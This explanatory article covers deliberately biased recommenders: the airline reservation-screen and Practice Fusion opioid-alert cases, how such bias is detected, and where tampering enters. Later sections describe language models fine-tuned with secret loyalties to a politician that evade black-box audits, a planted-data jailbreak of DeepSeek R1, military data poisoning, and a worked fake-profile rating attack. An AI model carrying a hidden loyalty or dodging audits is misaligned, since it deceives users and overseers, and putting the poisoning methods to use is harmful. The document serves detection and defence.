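# Deliberately biased AI recommenders: how they are made and how to detect them

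## What a deliberately biased recommender is

A recommender is any AI system that ranks options or advises a person what to do. It is deliberately biased when somebody has intentionally skewed its results against its users' interests without telling them. Recommenders include the software that orders a news feed or decides which products a shop's website shows first, a chat assistant when somebody asks it which phone to buy, and the prompts that suggest a test or treatment while a doctor has a patient's record open. People rely on these systems because they cannot compare all the options themselves, which gives anyone who profits from their choices a reason to skew the results.

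Court papers and government reports document two such cases in detail. Both involve software far simpler than current AI. People set the rules by hand, so we can identify the change someone made and the financial motive for it.

### Airline reservation screens

From the mid-1970s, several US airlines put computer terminals in travel agents' offices for looking up flights, booking seats and printing tickets. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit explained in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) that each airline built its system to market its own flights, but had to list its rivals' flights too because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had more than one system. Agencies with 43% of the trade used American Airlines' SABRE, the largest system, and agencies with another 27% used United's Apollo.

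The owner's flights came first on the screen. The court illustrated one technique with a hypothetical customer who wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at noon, and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute "penalty" to Frontier's flight, sorts it as though it left at 12:30, and lists it below United's. The screen still shows the true departure times, which an alert agent can read. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a few such techniques could push a rival's more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only after pressing another button.

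The owners gained, though nobody has established how much. The court thought the advantage looked small but was apparently worth millions of dollars in extra fares. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed the competing estimates. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that an agency's use of Apollo instead of another airline's system raised United's revenue by 13%. United later argued that only about half of this was new business and that the rest was business it had avoided losing to the other system. For SABRE, consultants hired by eleven rival airlines estimated the profit from extra bookings at nearly $550 million from 1978 to 1990. GAO found double-counting in the consultants' work and judged the evidence too weak to support any figure. The extra bookings also had causes besides the order of the list, so even an accurate total would overstate the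 value of the ranking alone.

The practice came to light because the people it hurt, travel agents and airlines that owned no system, could see it and complained to Congress. Congress asked the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers to investigate, and they began in 1982. In July 1984 the Board issued a rule that forbade airlines from biasing their displays, and it took effect that November.

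Even so, the bias did not stop at once. In a March 1985 statement on computerized reservation systems, Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole (1985) announced that American, United and TWA had each promised to remove "any deliberate bias" from their integrated flight displays, which implies that some remained. A year later, Delta accused American of bringing the bias back by ranking flights on elapsed time. Delta calculated that if one $200 round trip a month were diverted on each of about 50,000 SABRE terminals, American's competitors would lose $120 million a year (Los Angeles Times, 1986). That figure is an illustration from a competitor, which owned a small reservation system itself, and not a measurement. Travellers care about journey time, so ranking on it is reasonable on its face, but somebody can still choose a reasonable criterion because of whom it favours.

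Regulators seem to have concluded that a list of banned tricks would always be incomplete. In the Federal Register (1997), the Transportation Department, which had inherited the rules, noted that it could use the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices against ranking abuses the rules didn't cover. The rules survived United's court challenge and lasted twenty years, as the department recounted in the Federal Register (2004) when it phased them out.

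### Opioid prompts in medical records

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free electronic health record software. Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid it to create clinical decision support alerts. These messages prompt the doctor to consider a test, an assessment or a treatment for the patient in the room. The fullest account of what went wrong is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in return for a deferred prosecution. It identifies the paying company only as "Pharma Co. X". That company was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which admitted its part in court in November 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

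Purdue was worried that doctors, alarmed by publicity about addiction, were prescribing lower doses of opioids. Practice Fusion's staff offered a remedy and estimated that it would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, a return of roughly six to eight times the cost. Purdue's marketing department paid $959,700 for the contract, which took effect in March 2016.

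The finished product had three alerts. One prompted the doctor to record a pain score. Another suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of four or more out of ten. The last was an instruction to make a follow-up plan, with an alphabetical drop-down menu of nine entries, from adjuvant drugs to surgery. One entry was opioid therapy, followed by "long-acting/extended release" in brackets; Purdue's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to appear.

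This menu was biased because it offered extended-release opioids at all, "on equal footing" with physiotherapy and paracetamol, to patients whose pain was less than severe or who had never taken an opioid. In guidelines published that same March, the US Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and, where they did start an opioid, to start with the immediate-release kind. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while they were designing the alert and left the advice out. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so steering doctors towards the whole class mostly meant steering them towards Purdue's products. The menu didn't name those products or put opioids at the top, so a reviewer who checked only for brand names or the order of the entries would have missed the bias.

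The paperwork would also have passed inspection. The contract included a promise to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. The two companies took the list of treatments from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids to the list, although the article carried a warning that it was not meant as clinical instruction on chronic pain. Practice Fusion admitted that the proposal included a research study partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

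The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, so Purdue paid less than half a cent per appearance. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. That comparison doesn't measure the size of the alert's effect, because the alert appeared for patients in pain, and the doctors who saw it most often probably treated more of these patients. The difference is consistent with what Practice Fusion told Purdue at a meeting in December 2016, that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release towards extended-release products since the launch. At the same meeting, Practice Fusion presented data in which extended-release opioids did worst of the treatments compared, with only 39% of patients on them reporting less pain afterwards.

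Detection was slow. A Purdue lawyer at that December meeting had doubts and considered a pause, but the papers Practice Fusion then supplied for legal review left out the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert stayed on. The government's first known demands for documents, from March 2017, concerned whether the software had properly earned its federal certification, not the alert. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported this from the disclosures of Practice Fusion's later owner. A grand jury subpoena followed in March 2019. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The facts the company admitted come largely from internal emails. In one, an employee remarked that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

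The settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes drafted its wording. No court has decided whether these allegations are true. Practice Fusion had to accept an independent overseer who could approve or refuse any future sponsored alert. Prosecutors later accused the company of giving the overseer too little access and of failing to replace the overseer after it resigned. The company denied this and paid a $200,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

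### The definition and where it gives out

Deliberate bias is an undisclosed preference for an outcome, put into a recommender on purpose and not justified by the user's interests. The beneficiary is the person, firm, state or item that the bias favours. It often owns the system, but it doesn't have to. Purdue was a customer, and the teaching case *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* notes that airlines with reservation systems could charge other airlines for better placement. Calling a result skewed also requires a baseline, which is what the system would recommend without the tampering. For the reservation screens, the baseline is the same list without the penalties. For the pain alert, it is something like a menu that followed the medical guidelines, which takes more judgement to specify.

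Accidental bias can skew a recommendation just as much as deliberate bias, but nobody intended it. Airline reservation systems also provide an example of this. In a later report, GAO described "architectural bias": several airlines and the two smallest system vendors believed that the shared design of these systems made booking the host airline easier and more reliable than booking its competitors. This could shift passengers to the host airline even if nobody wrote a penalty into the ranking. If the owner discovers such a bias and leaves it in place because it is profitable, it seems right to call it deliberate, since keeping it is a decision. The same display can therefore go from accidentally to deliberately biased without any change to the code.

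Douglas Yeung discusses this overlap in *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, a short essay published in Scientific American in October 2018. He is listed there as a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. At the time, public discussion of biased AI was mostly about unplanned harm. Yeung warned that people might deliberately introduce bias through the data that systems learn from, and that they might not have to alter any of it. Many datasets already have known biases, so an attacker can choose one whose bias suits their purpose, train on it, and later claim ignorance. Yeung called the result "plausible deniability" and expected malicious intent to be very hard to prove.

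Yeung's essay is an opinion piece about what could happen, and it documents no actual attack of this kind. Still, the pain alert closely resembles the pattern he describes. Its designers took a list from a respected journal and added one item, and without the emails the menu could have been mistaken for careless medicine. Yeung also suggests that motive may not matter, because any bias is a flaw that needs fixing. That is mostly true for whoever has to repair the system, but motive matters more when deciding whether to keep trusting the supplier, because someone who has planted one preference may have planted others.

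Nobody gains from an ordinary error, such as recommending a restaurant that closed last year. Over many questions, such errors tend not to favor any one company or product, so a single bad recommendation is weak evidence of deliberate bias.

Advertising also has a beneficiary and is placed intentionally, but it differs from deliberate bias because the reader knows it is advertising. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee drew a similar distinction, warning the salesman on the Purdue account that it had "legal implications" to say a sponsor's money had influenced clinical decisions, unlike a marketing programme that displayed a banner. A disclosure counts only if it reaches the person who is choosing and covers the preference itself. Travel agents knew which airline owned the terminal on their desk, but not which flights the airline had moved to the second screen, and the traveller on the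 telephone knew even less.

Open personalisation falls outside the definition because it serves the user. A bookshop that shows thrillers to someone who buys thrillers favours some books over others, but for a reason the customer would recognise and probably endorse. Personalisation can also hide a deliberate bias. The pain alert, for example, responded to each patient's own pain scores, but the sales pitch behind it had listed patients new to opioids as a group to target.

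A shop that ranks its own brand first is harder to classify. Suppose an online shop sells batteries from a dozen makers along with its own, and always lists its own first. If the shop sorts by price and its batteries are the cheapest, the baseline also puts them first, so there is no bias. If they appear in a box labelled as the shop's own brand, above the actual ranking, this is advertising. If the list is headed "best match" and the shop has added a bonus to its own products' scores without disclosing it, the ranking is deliberately biased, as the airlines' rankings were.

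Most real shops probably fall somewhere between these. For example, a shop may put its name on the packet and mention deep in its terms of use that profit margins can affect the order. The shop can argue that everyone expects a shopkeeper to push his own goods, and that he paid for the shelves. United and American argued similarly when they told Congress that their profits were a fair return on their innovation. But shoppers use a ranking because they can't inspect everything on offer, and they read "best" as meaning best for them. The sensible test seems to be what the shop leads an ordinary customer to believe about how it sorted the list. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough by that test, though reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere. In the airline case, regulators banned the bias instead of just requiring disclosure, with an exception that allowed it against certain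 foreign airlines.

### How the systems arrive at a recommendation

Where a recommender can be biased depends on how it works. Most product and media rankings use collaborative filtering, which predicts how a person would rate something from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The ratings can be represented as a large table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all the cells are empty because each user has tried only a fraction of the items, and the system predicts the missing ratings.

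In the classic version the system first measures how closely each pair of users agrees on the items that both have rated, as a number between −1 (opposite tastes) and 1 (identical tastes). To predict Ana's rating of a film she hasn't seen, it takes the users most like her who have seen it and notes how far each rated it above or below their own usual level. It then averages those differences, giving the most similar users the most weight:

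predicted rating = Ana's average + (sum of similarity × difference) ÷ (sum of similarities, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose Ana's average rating is 3 stars. Ben, whose similarity to her is 0.9, rated the film 1.5 stars above his own average. Cara, whose similarity to Ana is 0.3, rated it 1 star below hers. Ana's predicted rating is 3 + (0.9 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1) ÷ 1.2, or about 3.9 stars. The system repeats this for every film Ana hasn't seen and shows her the films with the highest predictions first.

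Newer versions usually learn a short list of numbers for each user and each item from the whole table, instead of comparing users directly. They predict a rating by multiplying the user's list by the item's list entry by entry and adding up the products. With either method, a pure collaborative filter has no information about the film itself and relies entirely on other people's behaviour, so anyone who can create fake users can feed it false evidence. Operators also commonly apply rules after the predictions, for example to hide items that are out of stock. An operator could add a modern equivalent of the airlines' 30-minute penalty at this stage, and checking the ratings would not reveal it.

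The first stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, is pre-training. The model receives an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. If the writing about a camera brand is mostly admiring, the model tends to pick up that favorable slant along with the facts.

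A model fresh from pre-training continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. This dataset typically includes example answers to imitate and judgements of which of two answers is better. Other firms can then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes. The operator, the company that offers the assistant to the public, also writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Users normally don't see these instructions. The operator can use them to set a polite tone or, just as easily, to have the assistant mention one hotel chain before the others.

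The software adds more text while the assistant is in use. Many assistants can search the web, and the software copies passages from the pages they find into the same stream of text as the user's question. Some also keep notes from earlier conversations, called memories, which the software adds to later ones. The model then writes its reply one token at a time based on all of this text, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce a different recommendation on another day. Someone can tamper with the process at any of these stages.

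When such an assistant recommends a savings account, there may be no table of scores behind the answer and no line of code that sets a preference. Any preference may be spread across the model's weights, or it may come from a sentence in the instructions or a web page the software fetched just before answering. An investigator with full access to an airline's system could have found the penalty and read off its size. With a language model, the same investigator usually has to infer a preference from many answers or study the model's internal workings, where methods are much less mature. Some systems combine the two designs, as when a shop's chat assistant takes a ranked list from a collaborative filter and explains it in prose.

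A decision-support tool can run on either design, or on hand-written rules like Practice Fusion's, but it adds a professional between the software and the person affected. The tool uses the details of the case to make a suggestion at the moment of decision, and the doctor, loan officer or travel agent then makes the choice. In principle this is a safeguard, because a trained person can refuse bad advice. But the patient or traveller never sees the recommendation and so can't complain about it, which leaves detection to busy professionals who see only their own cases. Travel agents did notice that their screens were biased, partly because the departure times were printed next to each flight. A doctor who looked at the pain menu saw nine respectable treatments, and the screen didn't show who had asked for one of them to be included.

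## Setting a baseline and listing who could tamper

To see what was wrong with Practice Fusion's pain menu, a person had to know two things that weren't on the screen: what the menu would have contained if nobody had paid for it, and who was in a position to change it. Anyone investigating a recommender should work out both before testing it. An answer is odd only in comparison with something, and an investigator who picks the comparison after seeing the answers can usually find one that makes the system look biased and another that makes it look unbiased.

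### Why a skew needs a baseline

Suppose a chat assistant recommends the same brand of running shoe in 60 out of 100 conversations. If an untampered assistant would do so in 58, there is almost nothing to explain. If it would do so in 20, something is pushing the brand. The size of the skew is a difference:

skew towards X = (how often the system recommends X) − (how often the baseline recommends X), on the same questions

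Lamerton and Roger (2026) use a very similar definition in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage extreme acts that would help one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that direction. They define such a loyalty as a measurable rise, compared with the original model, in the probability of outputs that favour the politician when the user holds such views.

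In one of their tests, an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition held 20 trial conversations with each model. The smallest trained model behaved loyally in 40% of them, while the original version of that model, which nobody had tampered with, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. The 40% was therefore not evidence of tampering, though it would have looked like a successful detection without the comparison. With so few trials, the gap between the two rates could be luck.

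The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of baseline, and the questions have to include situations in which the suspected beneficiary has something to gain. When the condition was present, the trained models favoured the politician in about 70% of conversations. On ordinary conversations they were almost identical to the originals, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) below 0.006, where 0 means no difference. A comparison on everyday questions would have missed the bias in all three models.

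### Four sources of a baseline

Written criteria, such as a medical guideline, a shop's advertised sort order or the terms of a tender, are usually the easiest source of a baseline. Somebody still has to work out what they imply for each case, and they help only where they settle the answer, which they seldom do in politics. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting advanced AI models from secret modification, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want the US government to test the models it buys for ideological bias, but concede that people disagree about what neutral means and that official verdicts could easily become politicised. Whoever benefits from the bias may also have chosen the criteria, as Delta accused American Airlines of doing with elapsed time. Criteria are safer if they predate the system and were written by someone with no stake in it.

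The best way to isolate a change is to compare the system with an earlier trusted version of itself. The investigator asks both versions the same questions, and any consistent difference must come from something that changed in between. This works only if somebody kept the old version, along with the ratings, rules and instructions it ran on, and can prove that the copy is genuine. The usual proof is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Developers of large models routinely save snapshots during training, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that a complete record of every training step would currently take too much storage to be practical.

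A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that it was clean at the time. If someone tampered with the model before the snapshot, both versions share the bias and the measured skew is zero. A saved version also goes out of date. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A 2020 model that nobody had tampered with would have looked skewed compared with a 2019 model.

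A third option is to ask an independent system, which requires a second subscription and some engineering. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that hidden loyalties should be uncorrelated between companies, because someone who corrupts one company's model is unlikely to have corrupted all the others. It proposes having models from several companies work on the same problem and check one another. It adds that this fails if one actor infiltrates every company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no comparable model exists.

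The check can fail more easily for everyday recommendations, because several companies train on the same public web pages and their assistants search those pages too. One planted article can influence all of them without a break-in, so agreement between three assistants about the best mattress is weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. With only two systems, you can't tell from it which one has the problem, and two systems nobody has tampered with can differ because their makers weigh price and quality differently.

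The last source is expert judgement on a fixed set of cases. Specialists decide what the right recommendation would be in each case, and the investigator runs the system on the same cases, then again after every update. This option costs the most, but it may be the only one where no standard or comparable product exists. The experts should commit to their answers before they see the system's, since people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions. They may also have ties to the beneficiary or share a view that is merely fashionable in their profession. If the panel is small, an AI model can grade most of the system's answers, provided that people check a sample. Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge with hand labels on 50 conversations and found 90% agreement. In all five disagreements, the AI judge found loyalty and the human did not.

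A fixed set of cases loses its value if the supplier learns what is in it, because the supplier can then make the system behave well on exactly those cases. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, warns that an attacker who can practise against the defender's tests in audits of AI models may have a very strong advantage, so companies may need to restrict who knows the details. Keeping some cases back for a single use is a precaution that takes little effort.

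Investigators can also build a partial baseline from the suspect system itself by changing only the name of the possible beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger's mid-sized model showed the loyal behaviour 18% of the time when tested with the politician's name, and 4% to 8% of the time with four other politicians' names. The method requires a correct guess about the beneficiary, and it can mislead when the options really differ, since a better camera should be recommended more often than a worse one.

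Any of the four sources can be wrong, so it makes sense to use two that would fail for different reasons, such as an old snapshot and an independent medical guideline. If a bias was already present when the developer saved the snapshot, comparing versions won't reveal it, but it will still conflict with the guideline.

### The ways in

The second task is to list the points where someone could have introduced bias. Banerjee and Aarne cover most of them for large language models. Ratings, ranking rules and fetched content matter more for shops and search assistants.

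| Entry point | Who can reach it | Access it takes | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and clicks | Sellers, customers, anyone who can open accounts | Public sign-up | The accounts and their activity, in the operator's logs |
| Training text | Anyone who publishes where developers collect text; data suppliers; the developer's staff | None beyond publishing, for public text; permission to edit the files, for private data | The text itself, if the developer recorded its source and date; nothing obvious in the finished model |
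| Feedback used in tuning | Users who rate answers; contractors who grade them; the developer's staff | A user account, or access to private training files | Feedback logs; a record of edits to the files, if one exists |
| Operator instructions and ranking rules | The operator's staff and managers; suppliers with administrator rights; intruders | Permission to change settings | Version history, approvals, contracts and emails |
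| Content read at the time of use | Anyone who controls a page, document or sensor that the system reads | None beyond publishing or sending the content | The content, if the system saved a copy; the live page may have changed since |
| Replaced model weights | Staff who can put a model into service; intruders who gain the same rights | Control over the files that run the live system | A hash that doesn't match the approved model; gaps in the approval records |

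Most of these traces exist only if someone was keeping records before the tampering. An operator that saves neither its old instructions nor the pages its assistant fetched will have little to examine later.

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger. An outsider can try to poison the data without breaking into anything, but can't control whether the planted text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. They compare this approach to "spray and pray". An insider who can read the filters and edit the private data used for fine-tuning is more likely to succeed. Outsiders can also influence fine-tuning by prompting a public assistant to give biased answers and then giving those answers a thumbs-up.

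Forethought's note gives more weight to the last row. It says that swapping the model in service for one that somebody has secretly fine-tuned or prompted could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, and that leading AI companies probably do not yet reliably prevent it. This is an impression from early 2026, not based on a survey. It still suggests comparing the model's hash and reading the settings history before searching the training set, which takes far more effort.

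These quick checks catch intruders well but often miss bias introduced by the owner. When United's managers wanted a penalty on rival flights, they could authorise it, and a log would have recorded the change as an approved business decision. If the operator is the suspect, the investigator learns more from contracts and correspondence, as the Practice Fusion case showed, and from a baseline the operator doesn't control.

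### Who would do it

*AI Integrity* compares four kinds of attacker in a table of motives, abilities, means of access and consequences if caught. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states the most likely to attack. States can break into networks, recruit employees or compromise suppliers, and they mainly risk diplomatic trouble. Insiders and terrorist organisations are both moderately likely to attack. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring has gaps, but they face prosecution. Terrorist organisations have limited skills, which mostly confine them to crude poisoning of public datasets. The fourth kind of attacker is an AI system that has developed goals of its own and tampers with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time probably could not do this.

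Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* instead ranks leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk, because a chief executive could direct an AI workforce to build in the loyalty without any other human knowing. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how likely an attack is and the other how dangerous it would be. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

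Neither ranking suits an ordinary shop or medical tool. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated attackers off their main list because stealing a model or running a ransomware scheme pays more for less effort than tampering. That may be right for criminals who would have to break into a leading AI company, but money motivated both the airline screens and the pain alert, and neither required a break-in. For a commercial recommender, the list of suspects should start with the operator, its suppliers, anyone who pays either of them, and the sellers of the items it ranks. Most of those names will be in payment records and the product catalogue.

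There is less evidence for the more alarming suspects. Banerjee and Aarne cite one real attack, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used in training. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The attack shows that a single outsider can get text into a major model's training data, but not that an outsider can steer its recommendations. The story that opens *AI Integrity*, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison an American coding assistant in 2028, is invented, and so is the disloyal chief executive in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

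### How widely the bias acts

After listing the suspects, the next step is to work out what their tampering would look like from outside. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, studies models that advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. A summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes two dimensions of these loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. At the narrow end it needs a specific trigger, such as a password, and at the broad end the model looks for an opportunity in every conversation. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from carrying out one action the attacker specified in advance to choosing whatever would help the beneficiary most.

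A predetermined recommendation has narrow action breadth because somebody chose the outcome beforehand. Its activation can range from broad to narrow. The airlines' penalties applied to every search that included a rival's flight. The pain alert appeared only for certain patients. A language model with a backdoor might recommend a particular fund only when the question contains a certain phrase.

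Language models complicate this because they can steer users toward the same choice in different ways. An assistant tuned to sell one brand of insurance might praise it in one conversation, leave out a competitor's lower price in the next, and ask a leading question in a third. A reviewer who searches the transcripts for a telltale sentence may find nothing, but counting which insurer each conversation ended up recommending would reveal the preference.

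A fixed outcome makes detection easier because the investigator knows what to count. If the bias is also active everywhere, a large enough set of questions and a decent baseline should expose it. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the least worrying kind of tampering for this reason. A system with a narrow trigger, however, matches its baseline on nearly every question, so passing ten thousand tests means little if none of them contained the trigger. In that case, examining the entry points may be more useful than examining the answers.

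When the model chooses for itself how to favor someone, there is no particular output to count, so the investigator has to ask whose interests its answers serve across many different decisions. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that a trigger could be almost any string of characters, but only a limited number of actors could plausibly plant a loyalty, so the defender can list them and test for each. Each test takes a lot of work because it has to cover a wide variety of situations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority beneficiaries at roughly 25, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and at 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. These are one author's guesses. For a shop that sells batteries from a dozen makers, the list is much shorter and consists of the brands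 on the packets.

Even when Lamerton and Roger wrote questions for an auditor who knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts. Their models also showed the loyalty only in narrow circumstances. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether anyone can build the broadest kind of loyalty, in which a model judges for itself when and how to help its beneficiary.

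The same summary gives an example from a public product. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to consult the stated views of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of the model having information about who had made it. This is a documented case of an undisclosed tilt towards one person, with fairly narrow activation and a recognisable action, but the tilt has not been shown to be deliberate. The model's outputs alone could not show whether it was, because a deliberately planted preference could produce the same outputs.

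### A tool that proposes courses of action

Military decision support is a hard test for all of this. Armed forces already use such tools. The US Army's 18th Airborne has used one, the Maven Smart System, in directing artillery fire, according to Probasco and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a more advanced version might work. In their example, analysts ask the tool to find targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the tool matches aircraft with munitions. When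 the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already in the area, and the tool offers a munition with a larger blast.

An adversary that wants its mobile missile launchers ranked low on that list could plant mislabelled images in the training data, feed false signals to the sensors, post misleading reports on the social media the tool collects, or recruit someone at a contractor who can edit the ranking rules. It could also attack through the commercial language model inside the tool; according to the memo, Maven reportedly uses Anthropic's Claude. On the two dimensions, this bias would have a fixed outcome and fairly narrow activation, since it affects only lists that include a launcher.

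Every source of a baseline is weaker here. Doctrine and the laws of war rule out some options but seldom leave only one. An earlier version of the tool may lack data on the enemy's current equipment. A second supplier's tool would probably use the same sensors, so a false signal could distort the output of both. The remaining source is experienced planners working through a fixed set of cases, but they have little to check their answers against. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A bad result also doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because an enemy's next move, like the next toss of a fair coin, is uncertain however much data the tool has.

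Unintended faults can also produce a skew that looks like sabotage. If the people training the tool reward confirmed hits, it may learn to prefer easy targets of little value. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also mention research in which leading language models showed a strong tendency to escalate simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. A tool built on such a model would look badly skewed towards attack compared with human planners, even if nobody had tampered with it. The same model before the contractor's tuning is a better baseline for finding out whether the contractor added a bias.

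To check for a bias involving launchers, planners could take their fixed cases and change only the type of vehicle, keeping its location and military value the same. If only launchers drop down the list, the tool deserves a closer look. But planners would already have to suspect this bias, and the test would miss one that depends on something absent from their cases, such as a particular marking painted on the roof.

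The officer who uses the tool is unlikely to notice the bias. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and a hurried analyst has no reason to question a launcher ranked fortieth. The tool's explanation may not help, because language models sometimes invent a rationale that fits what the user expects. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

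The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover tools that only advise, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want it to. They list technical failures, including poisoned data and hidden triggers, and cite experiments with advanced models to argue that the same failures could plausibly happen in military use. They describe no case of an adversary biasing such a tool.

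### Poisoning as a state weapon

There is evidence, however, that people in the armed forces are discussing it. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data that its adversaries use to train military AI. One of his examples is a drone that misidentifies American vehicles, a planted error that would benefit the United States. The article appeared on a forum connected with the military academy at West Point and states that the views are the author's own. It reveals no operation, so it shows that a serving officer can make this case in public but not whether any government has acted on it.

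Conti's legal argument relies on Title 50, the part of US law that covers covert action. Such action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He does not claim that the laws of war bind these operations in peacetime, but he would still follow their principles, which means corrupting only military systems, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and expecting a concrete military advantage. He says poisoning would make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it.

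He concedes several strategic objections. Adversaries can use the same method against the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. They may also keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if it kills civilians. The practice could erode trust in AI everywhere. He still concludes that national security and the safety of American troops justify the method, given proper oversight.

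CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, by contrast, asks states to commit to restraint in offensive operations that target AI systems. CSET also warns that technical failures in military AI could combine with human and strategic factors to cause miscalculation and escalation in a crisis. Poisoning would deliberately introduce such failures without the operators' knowledge.

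The legal case also depends on how precisely an attacker can control the effects. Conti wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, so that a corrupted system doesn't harm civilians. An agent inside the adversary's laboratory might be able to build such triggers, and Conti rates this route the most likely to succeed but also the hardest and riskiest. Someone who plants data from outside can't choose which systems will train on it, and usually can't test what the finished system will do. If a poisoned drone fails to recognise an American vehicle, it may fire at something else, and the attackers couldn't reliably predict what.

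## How fake users and ratings move a ranking

Fake users can mislead a collaborative filter because it relies entirely on what users do. In a fake-profile attack, which researchers also call shilling or profile injection, an attacker opens many accounts and uses them to rate or click on items so that the system recommends a target item more often. The attacker doesn't change the operator's ranking code. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the system trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

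### Two fake neighbours

Take a very simple collaborative filter, which predicts a user's rating of an item by averaging the ratings of the five most similar users who have rated it. Suppose Ana is shopping for a kettle, and her five nearest neighbours gave one model 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 stars:

(2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.4

The kettle's maker now opens two accounts whose other ratings match Ana's more closely than those of two of her real neighbours. The fake accounts take those two places. They give the kettle 5 stars each, and the neighbours they displace had given it 3 and 2:

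(2 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3.4

The prediction has risen by a full star although no real customer has changed their mind. The fake users raised it by adding two high ratings and pushing two honest ones out of the calculation.

A larger neighbourhood dilutes the effect. If the system averaged fifty neighbours with the same mean of 2.4, the two fakes would raise the prediction only to 2.5. Raising the prediction also doesn't guarantee that Ana will see the kettle, because twenty other kettles may still score higher. Researchers therefore usually measure exposure, the share of real users whose top ten or twenty recommendations include the target.

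The two accounts could do this only because they were among the five users most similar to Ana. An account that had rated only the kettle would share no rated items with her, so the system would have no basis for treating it as a neighbour. An account that gave everything five stars would also fail under the more careful formula described earlier, because its rating of the kettle would be no higher than its own average. The attacker therefore has to add a plausible history of high and low ratings, known as filler, that matches the tastes of the people they want to reach.

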